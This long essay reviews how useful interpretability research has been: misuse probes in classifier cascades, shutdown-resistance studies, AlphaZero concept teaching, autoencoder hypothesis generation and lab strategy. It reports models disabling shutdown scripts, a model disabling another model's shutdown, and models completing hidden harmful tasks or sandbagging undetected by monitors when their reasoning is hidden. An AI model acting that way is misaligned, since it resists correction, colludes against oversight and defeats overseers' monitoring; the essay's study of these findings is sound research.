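The system refuses the request if the combined score is high enough. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because each one only triggers the classifier.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the text as it appears, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't raise an alarm. They also weighted each position in proportion to *e* raised to its average score. Positions with low scores then count for little, so the probe doesn't learn to flag every harmless opening. The probe did worst when the researchers left out both the averaging and the weighting.

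In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

Most of the saving comes from replacing an expensive first stage. An intermediate version of the system used a small language model there, which passed on about 10% of the traffic and accounted for 77% of the total cost. On a scale where the previous generation of classifiers costs 100, this version cost 27.8. With a nearly free probe as the first stage, only the other 23% remains, and the second stage has about half as much to do:

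27.8 × 0.23 × (5.5 / 10) ≈ 3.5

This matches the cost that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
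| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The comparison with the original 0.38% makes the probe look better than it is, because the two versions just before the final one refused fewer queries than it did. The attack results don't show that the probe made the system safer, either. The people Anthropic paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, they would have expected to find 1.7, and would have found one or none about half the time by chance. The table does show that the system became about eight times cheaper without an obvious loss of protection. Outsiders can rarely see what would have happened without the method, but here they can see it roughly, because Anthropic had built and tested a similar system without a probe.

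Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the 0.05% refusal rate is also roughly the false alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and that the system catches them all. Then, of the 500 refusals in every million exchanges, 10 are correct and 490 are mistakes. A company may well accept this ratio for weapons that could kill many people, but it explains why so much of the work goes into reducing false alarms.

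On recorded attacks, the probe by itself did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

The rates in the table are Anthropic's own figures and come from its own programme. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the system, as did the research organisation FAR.AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe. These jailbreaks work on most questions of a given kind, and finding them took considerable effort and automated tools.

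### Long prompts and disguised attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with hacking. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its score over all *n* tokens in the prompt:

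score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ

Here *xⱼ* is the list of activations at token *j*, and *w* is the list of weights the probe has learned. A malicious request hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code hardly changes this average. Using the highest score instead catches nearly all such requests, but then any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt can set off a false alarm. The researchers settled on averaging the scores over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest of those averages.

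| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The researchers trained all three probes on short prompts. Training a probe on long ones also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

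The overall error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. By this measure, the chosen probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Used alone, the probe would also raise about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary short prompts, compared with 3,000 for Flash.

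Google DeepMind's cascade relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to a language model, Flash, only when the score is in between. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, the cascade's cost relative to checking every prompt with Flash is roughly the fraction of prompts that Flash checks. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash checks about 2% of prompts. The error was lowest when Flash checked about 8%, which would still cost only about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. The results are uncertain enough that the small differences in accuracy may not be real, but the difference in cost is too large to be in doubt.

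The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a piece of code, and the system keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently found one, based on taking the highest scores, that did about as well as the researchers' own. The search needed a reliable measure of performance but no explanation of what the probe was detecting, which supports Google DeepMind's decision to class such probes as "model internals" rather than interpretability.

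Google now runs probes against misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this. The deployment shows that the company considered probes worth running, but the published error rates come from test sets and don't measure how many attacks the probes have stopped. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

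### When reading the reasoning was enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also described a problem it solved without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that some models resist being shut down. In its test, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that the machine will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. The model can find and disable the shutdown script, and some models did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

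This looks like self-preservation, and a researcher might reasonably search the activations for signs of it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* started instead with what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted, because white-box methods take a lot of resources to use on such a large model. The model seemed confused. It could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the team changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

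The new prompt was a fair test of the explanation, because the model could have kept resisting. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction can override. The main evidence against such a preference is that the model's reasoning was about finishing the task, so the conclusion depends on whether that reasoning reliably shows why it resisted.

The explanation also doesn't cover every model. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted. Resistance also depended on the prompt's wording, and the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, a stricter prompt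 reduced resistance in most cases, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models still resisted occasionally after the clarification. It suspects that they treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but it could not investigate because those models are closed.

BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance could return without any ambiguity in the instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests something similar can happen. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models the chance to save another AI model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good interactions with the other model. One of the researchers told Fortune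 that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task, so the explanation that worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't obviously apply.

Even so, the original study is a good argument for trying simple methods first. The team had an answer for the model it was studying before it needed to train a probe or an autoencoder, and a more elaborate method would have been worth the extra work only if it improved on that answer.

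### How long written reasoning will stay informative

Reading the reasoning is a strong baseline only while models write down what matters. One of Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, SHADE-Arena, gives some idea of how much depends on this. Researchers tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one together, while another model watches for anything suspicious. When the monitor could read Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task undetected 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic attributes even those cases to mistakes by the monitor. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the rate rose to 43%. The previous record under the same conditions was 31%, by Claude Opus 4.1.

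In a second test with a similar pattern, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to imitate a weaker model without arousing suspicion. It managed to lower its performance by more than a third, but only when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. These results indicate how much less effective a monitor would be if the reasoning stopped being informative, but they don't predict how often the model would misbehave on its own, because in both tests it was told to.

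That could happen without anyone hiding the text, because a model may leave things out. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4.6 concerned knowledge that the model had but didn't mention. The LessWrong critique of the Opus 4.8 audit objects more generally that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Mowshowitz expects later versions of Opus to get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less, partly because it will be too obvious to them that they are being tested to need stating. In discussing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no good way to decide when, or how far, to trust a monitor that relies on reasoning.

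Activations are the natural place to look for what a model doesn't write, but the methods for reading them are not ready to replace reading a model's written reasoning. The features that Anthropic found for test awareness explained only a small part of the difference between good and bad behaviour in answers that didn't mention a test. The best time to improve these methods is while models still write down most of their reasoning, because researchers can check what they find in the activations against the text.

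## Discoveries about the world and help for human users

Some people study a model to find out what it has learned about chess, politics or biology, and others want an explanation that helps them decide whether to accept its answer. Unlike an audit, which examines the model for its own sake, these uses are meant to improve what a person knows or decides, and they leave the model unchanged. A network's internal patterns can be wrong about the world, so a claimed discovery needs confirmation from outside the model. It also needs a comparison with what people could have learned by simpler means.

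### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's activations

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network had learned to represent many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters. David Bau had this study in mind when he called empowering people his lab's most important aim.

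The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches a tree of possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers looked for a direction *v* that was more strongly present along the chosen continuation than along worse ones in the same tree:

*v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ is the list of activations along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ the list along a worse one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points higher than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

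They then removed concepts that they couldn't teach to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

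To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

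The novelty filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, so a concept could pass because grandmasters understand it but seldom get to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to judge, partly because their method doesn't describe a concept in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. Provoking a weakness is an old idea. The surprising part is that a queen sacrifice several moves later works because of the pawn move and would lose without it.

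Four grandmasters took part. The researchers thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in the acknowledgements of an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each player solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told the players what the concepts were. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

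| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the numbers of rises and falls imply at least 0.3. A gain this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published error were right.

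The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, or after seeing its calculations for unrelated positions. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with so few puzzles the second set could still have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the answers were counterintuitive, which made them distrust their first idea. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, though they argue that top players look for less obvious moves anyway. Random positions from AlphaZero's games would have been a suitable control for the grandmasters, as they were for the student network. Kramnik, one of the players, also co-authored the 2022 study, so he already knew AlphaZero's chess well.

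A simpler way of teaching might also have worked. People had already studied AlphaZero's games by hand and noticed habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. A trainer could have shown the grandmasters positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, without extracting any directions. The grandmasters never saw the directions, which served only to choose and group the puzzles. The study is good evidence that top players can learn from well-chosen examples of AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't show how much using the activations improved the choice of examples.

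### Hypotheses from collections of text

Social scientists often have thousands of texts and an outcome to explain, such as which headlines attract clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use an autoencoder to suggest explanations. An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few features. Lasso, a standard regression method that keeps only a few variables, then picks the features that best predict the outcome. A language model reads texts that activate a chosen feature and describes what they have in common, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

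A description may predict the outcome less well than the feature does, because the two don't match exactly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let *S* be the gap between its average in texts that have a property and its average in texts that don't. Then:

|*S*(description) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − *q*) / *r*

The value *q* is either the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature or the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description, whichever is smaller. The value *r* is usually close to 1, because most texts neither activate a given feature nor fit its description. Suppose texts with a feature get clicks 30 percentage points more often than texts without it. If *q* is 0.9, texts that fit the description must get clicks at least about 20 points more often than texts that don't. If *q* is 0.6, the formula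 guarantees no difference. A feature that predicts the outcome very well may therefore still be useless as a hypothesis if it is badly described.

The researchers tested the method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely mainly on language models.

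Many of the hypotheses are unsurprising. For example, Republicans discuss illegal immigration, and reviewers who plan to come back give higher ratings. Movva and colleagues report that earlier detailed analyses of two of the datasets had missed some of the others. The tests confirm that these patterns exist in the texts, but an editor who makes a headline more surprising may not get more clicks. Ordinary methods that compare word frequencies or sort texts by topic might have found some of the same patterns, but they return lists of words or documents that someone still has to interpret.

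An autoencoder also produces so many candidate features that some will predict the outcome by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses this by pairing the features with statistical tests designed for large numbers of variables. It also uses an autoencoder trained on a separate body of text. Another problem arises if, say, members of one party speak more often about farming, because a feature for farming would then predict a speaker's party without showing how the parties differ when they discuss it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for variables such as topic when selecting features.

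This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, but nobody was trying to explain the model that produced the lists of numbers. It is therefore evidence that one of the field's tools is useful, more than evidence that the field understands networks. The same five researchers also wrote *Position*, which uses this result as one of its two main examples of autoencoders discovering unknown concepts. A comparison by an independent team would be valuable, especially since Kantamneni and colleagues found that a plain classifier could reveal the same kind of clue.

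### Biology and medicine

Goodfire's 2025 study of Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA, found biologically relevant structure in the model's activations. Biologists recognise this structure, so finding it is evidence that the model has learned some biology and that the method can detect it, but it isn't a discovery about living things. Orgad and colleagues, who cite the study, claim only that it demonstrates a potential to guide research. The work is at the earlier stage that chess research had reached in 2022, after the study by McGrath and colleagues.

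A discovery in biology would need a feature that matches nothing already known, a prediction based on that feature, and a laboratory test of the prediction. It would also need a comparison with ordinary statistics. Biologists already find many important stretches of DNA by checking which ones stay the same across species, so a feature that only points to those stretches adds little.

Orgad and colleagues' medical examples are about using models safely. In one, Prenosil and colleagues combined GPT-4 with explicit rules to extract information from medical reports, so that radiologists could check how the system reached a result. The transparency comes from the rules, so the example is not evidence that studying activations is useful. In another, researchers used activation patching to find that a model may rely too much on patients' demographic details. This is useful to know about the model,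 but doctors learn nothing new about disease from it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Orgad and colleagues warn that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, citing an online experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). Participants looked at data about 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The researchers arranged for the suggestions to be right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants also saw which facts had counted for or against the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

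The 283 participants analyzed were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored about 73%, so people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. When the suggestion contradicted their first answer, participants switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Written explanations were the most persuasive, but among people without experience of AI, those who read one switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and 73% of the cases where it was wrong.

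This supports the statement by Orgad and colleagues, but less strongly than the citation suggests. Spillner and colleagues designed the experiment to answer other questions, and turned to an exploratory analysis after 87% of the participants given an instruction hidden in an explanation failed to follow it. The groups also differed in more than the explanations they saw. Participants who saw highlights or no explanation received suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance, and the researchers worked backwards from those suggestions to produce the highlights. Participants who saw charts or texts received the output of a real, deliberately weakened model.

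Reviews of many such experiments are a better basis for the claim. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that some studies found explanations helped people and AI do better together, while others found no improvement over the AI's answer without an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that also found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

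To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs at least three conditions:

- People decide alone.
- People decide after seeing the model's answer.
- People decide after seeing the model's answer and the explanation.

Researchers can measure the effect of a model's answer by comparing people who decide alone with people who see the answer. They can measure the effect of the explanation by comparing people who see only the answer with people who see both. If they compare only people who decide alone with people who see both, they may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer. They should also record how well the model does by itself, because if people using the model do worse than the model alone, they might do better to follow its answers.

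*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested the three conditions with three fraud analysts, using real data and a fraud detection model in commercial use. The analysts were slightly more accurate with the model's score and an explanation than with the score alone, but most accurate with only the data. Without the data-only condition, the company might have concluded that it should add explanations, even though the analysts did better without the model. Three analysts are far too few to settle whether this holds generally.

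A fourth condition would test whether the content of the explanation matters by giving some participants an explanation that sounds reasonable but doesn't describe the model, much as Adebayo and colleagues ran saliency maps on random networks. If people decide equally well with it, the accuracy of the real explanation isn't what helped them. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) gives a reason to test this. In that study, people judged health claims before and after receiving advice from an AI system, and advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs as much as advice with no explanation. More plausible explanations were more persuasive, but their quality mattered much less than whether people received advice at all.

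Researchers also have to measure the decisions people make. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) points out that earlier experiments had focused on trust, ease of interpretation and satisfaction. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's opinions of an explanation nor their results on a simplified task predicted how well they made the actual decision. This is a serious problem for Doshi-Velez and Kim's cheaper form of evaluation, which uses lay people and simple tasks. It also limits what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' dashboard, one of the few examples that uses a language model's internals. The dashboard displays what a model has inferred about its user. People said they valued it for spotting biased behaviour, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that they made better decisions.

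Most of these experiments tested lists of influential inputs, so they can't show whether an account of a model's mechanism would work better. As with the lists, though, people may skim such an account, or believe it whether or not the model is right.

### Induction heads and the design of Mamba

Researchers who design new models also use what interpretability finds. The standard example is the claim by Orgad and colleagues that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced Mamba. A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, *h*, which it updates at each token *x*:

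*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

In earlier models of this kind, *A* and *B* were the same for every token. In Mamba they depend on the current token, so the model can keep important information and discard the rest. An induction head has to be similarly selective, because it must find one relevant earlier word among many irrelevant ones.

Interpretability research had a limited influence on Mamba, the architecture Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in a 2023 paper. They use two artificial tasks to explain why a model needs selective updates. In one, the model has to copy certain tokens and ignore the others between them. The other is named after induction heads and tests the same ability. Gu and Dao cite interpretability research for the hypothesis that induction heads account for much of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. The research gave them a reason to care about the induction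 heads task and a way to test their design, but they did not copy a circuit from another architecture.

Mamba's designers might have reached the same design without the interpretability finding. The copying task, which adapts an older test of memory, exposes much the same weakness in earlier state-space models. The Mamba paper therefore doesn't meet Orgad and colleagues' own requirement that the decision would have been different without interpretability. It is good evidence that the finding helped the designers choose what to test, a more modest success than the usual account suggests.

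## What the disagreement means for choosing research

The influence of induction heads on Mamba is a single case, and anyone deciding how to spend a research budget would want to know how typical it is. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used citations to study this question in *From Insights to Actions*. They collected the 2018 to 2023 papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, along with the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. They also surveyed 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

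Other researchers do cite interpretability work. A random interpretability paper from 2023 has more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year 57.1% of the time. To see what the citations led to, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from other subfields that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of them proposed a new method. But no interpretability work had strongly influenced 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from other subfields.

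These figures are weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar assigns the label of strong influence, but the label doesn't show whether a new method would have existed without the cited work. Mosbach and colleagues include in their count any work that seeks a deeper understanding of language systems. Some of the new methods reduce bias and cite datasets for measuring stereotypes, which can be built without looking inside a network. The initial sample leaves out the main machine-learning conferences and the online posts where much mechanistic work appears. Without the same count for another subfield, it is also unclear whether 28 out of 50 is high.

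Most respondents thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than other respondents did, perhaps because they know the average paper and not just the famous ones. One respondent complained that the survey covered only whether the work was useful, when the real choice is whether it is the best use of limited time. This is a fair objection to the whole study for anyone choosing between projects.

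Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at the machine-learning conference ICML, were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This share depends on how many reviewers read each paper. If three people judged each paper independently, each would have to flag only about 8% of papers to produce a share that high (1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%). The workshop also attracted people who were trying to do actionable work, so the share might be higher elsewhere.

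Estimates of how many people take each approach are rougher still. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers take the pragmatic approach. That would be roughly 15–30% of the field, but the category is very loose. The review's examples include the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Google DeepMind's team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded. It believes that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven research, but is less sure how many people are attempting complete reverse engineering.

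### Why practical uses are rare

Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of uses partly on what the field rewards. Researchers can publish an interpretability paper because its method is new, without showing that anyone can use it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Interpretability also has no agreed benchmarks that a new method must improve on, as most of machine learning does.

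Leo Gao also complains about incentives, but he wants the field to value rigour much more. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he writes that a paper with a stricter test may seem no more impressive than earlier ones, so nobody wants to write it. If he and Orgad and colleagues are both right, the field rewards novelty at the expense of both usefulness and rigour.

Simplified experiments are another barrier to practical use. Many studies examine how a model predicts a single token, which makes the experiments easier to control. But people use models to write long answers, and the findings may not apply there.

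Access is also a problem, because most methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for their most powerful models. So outside researchers can't study the models that worry them most. Even a newcomer who has the weights must learn specialised software, and may reasonably choose a simpler tool.

The companies provide a rough test of these explanations, because their researchers have access to the model weights and probably depend less on publishing. Access helps, since the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the misuse probes for Claude and Gemini all came from teams that had it. But Google DeepMind's team had the same advantages when it got disappointing results from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods on open models, in comparisons that researchers had designed around practical tasks. Better incentives would probably lead researchers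 to attempt useful work more often and report more failures, but they can't make a weak method more effective.

### What the laboratories have chosen

Google DeepMind says it changed strategy partly because years of work had not removed the main obstacles to complete reverse engineering, such as the errors in sparse autoencoders and the way networks compensate when a researcher disables a part. It also saw new opportunities to study models that recognise tests and cheat at tasks, which earlier models hardly did. Most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on such behaviour, which often involves large models, long reasoning and many actions in a row.

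In his summary of the interview, Wiblin describes Nanda as moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda wasn't sure that the expected value of joining the field had fallen much, because he had become less hopeful about the riskiest projects but more hopeful about modest ones. If the expected values are similar, a researcher with one career might prefer the safer option. A funder who supports many projects has less reason to, because one large success can make up for many failures.

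OpenAI has kept a team on a riskier project. When it announced Gao's sparse models in November 2025, it called the work "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. It planned to extend the method to larger models and catalogue the patterns that recur in their circuits, which might help researchers decide what to look for in a leading model. OpenAI presents this research as a complement to its other safety work, so its choice doesn't imply that practical methods matter less.

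Interpretability has been central to Anthropic since the company's founding. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes a race between progress in interpretability and progress in AI. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as doctors do with an MRI scan. But he thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wants other companies and academics to invest more in interpretability, and governments to require companies to disclose how they use it in testing. He also supports export controls on chips because they might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and democracies could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

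If AI advances as fast as Amodei fears, his scan would arrive three to nine years late, and a two-year lead wouldn't close the gap. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is sooner but seems a more modest goal. Amodei points out that every advance still helps developers find more problems. That is true of tools that work while incomplete, but less so of a proof that a model will never lie, which is of little use until it is nearly finished. His urgency is therefore a better argument for funding interpretability in general than for funding its most ambitious form.

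Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in this direction. Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components, but over the previous year had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons became more pressing during 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team still does some basic science, including work on how models think and how their training generalises.

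Security problems also led OpenAI to look outside the company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

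The sum is striking for a field in which the first successes of sparse autoencoders had attracted tens of millions of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. But one buyer's interest at that price is weak evidence that the methods work.

Goodfire's *intentional design* describes a plan to use interpretability to steer how models learn during training. The plan would have to avoid teaching models to hide problems, which is a risk of training against an internal signal. In *on optimism for interpretability*, a Goodfire researcher is confident that the necessary tools are possible and asks only whether they will arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use. Because Goodfire sells interpretability tools, its results should carry more weight than its optimism about the field.

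### The beliefs behind the choice

Much of the choice depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years, so it particularly values work that would be useful by then. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it arrives within five years, and that safety research must be ready before it does. A project that can't help anyone for six years then loses at least half its expected value.

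The team's case doesn't depend entirely on short timelines, though. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years even if general intelligence is 20 years away. It believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and research goes faster when researchers can check each one. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive late would still have to dispute this view of progress to reject the approach. Gao agrees frequent feedback is essential, but thinks ambitious research already gets it from increasingly strict tests of its explanations.

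When people expect powerful AI to arrive also affects how closely they expect it to resemble present systems. If it arrives in three years, its design will have little time to change, so methods that work on today's language models are more likely to remain useful. Someone who expects it in 20 years has more reason to share Gao's preference for knowledge that would outlast those models.

People should also consider what they can do better than others. Google DeepMind thinks interpretability researchers are unusually good at working with a model's internals, at investigating puzzling behaviour in depth and at finding things nobody thought to look for. It recommends the pragmatic approach outside companies too, since simple techniques need less computing power. Amodei recommends interpretability to academics partly because it resembles basic science. Academics usually can't audit an unreleased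 model, but they can study a small open one for years. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore sensibly choose different work, one auditing models at a company and the other studying circuits at a university.

Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability already attracts too many people compared with other safety research, because its puzzles are appealing and it has good teaching materials. He advises anyone with no preference to choose a more neglected subject. But he also thinks people overestimate how easily researchers can switch between subjects, and expects he would be much less effective in another one.

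AI agents may change these calculations by making research labour cheap. Computing power would then become the main constraint, and Nanda thinks this favours interpretability, because few of its projects involve training a language model. Researchers can also reuse tools that take a lot of computing power to train, such as sparse autoencoders. In July 2025, he suspected that AI was already speeding up interpretability more than the development of leading models, because coding assistants were better at quick prototypes than at huge shared codebases. He based this partly on the unusual productivity of his latest group of students, though he admitted that they might just be very good.

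This advantage doesn't apply to all interpretability research. Gao's sparse models are expensive mainly because of the computation they need. Cheap labour wouldn't remove that expense, though it would help with explaining the resulting circuits.

One supporter of ambitious research, commenting on Gao's post, hopes that AI will do much of the research and that work done now will help prepare for it. But if an agent will soon do in a day what takes a person a year, the person might do better to spend that year on something else. The agents will need a reliable way to distinguish a correct explanation from a plausible one, so better tests of explanations seem worth developing for both ambitious and pragmatic researchers. Such tests would also help if a misaligned agent tried to sabotage the research, a danger that Nanda raises. He thinks sabotage is a greater problem where results are less objective,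 and puts interpretability somewhere in the middle.

### Limits on exploration

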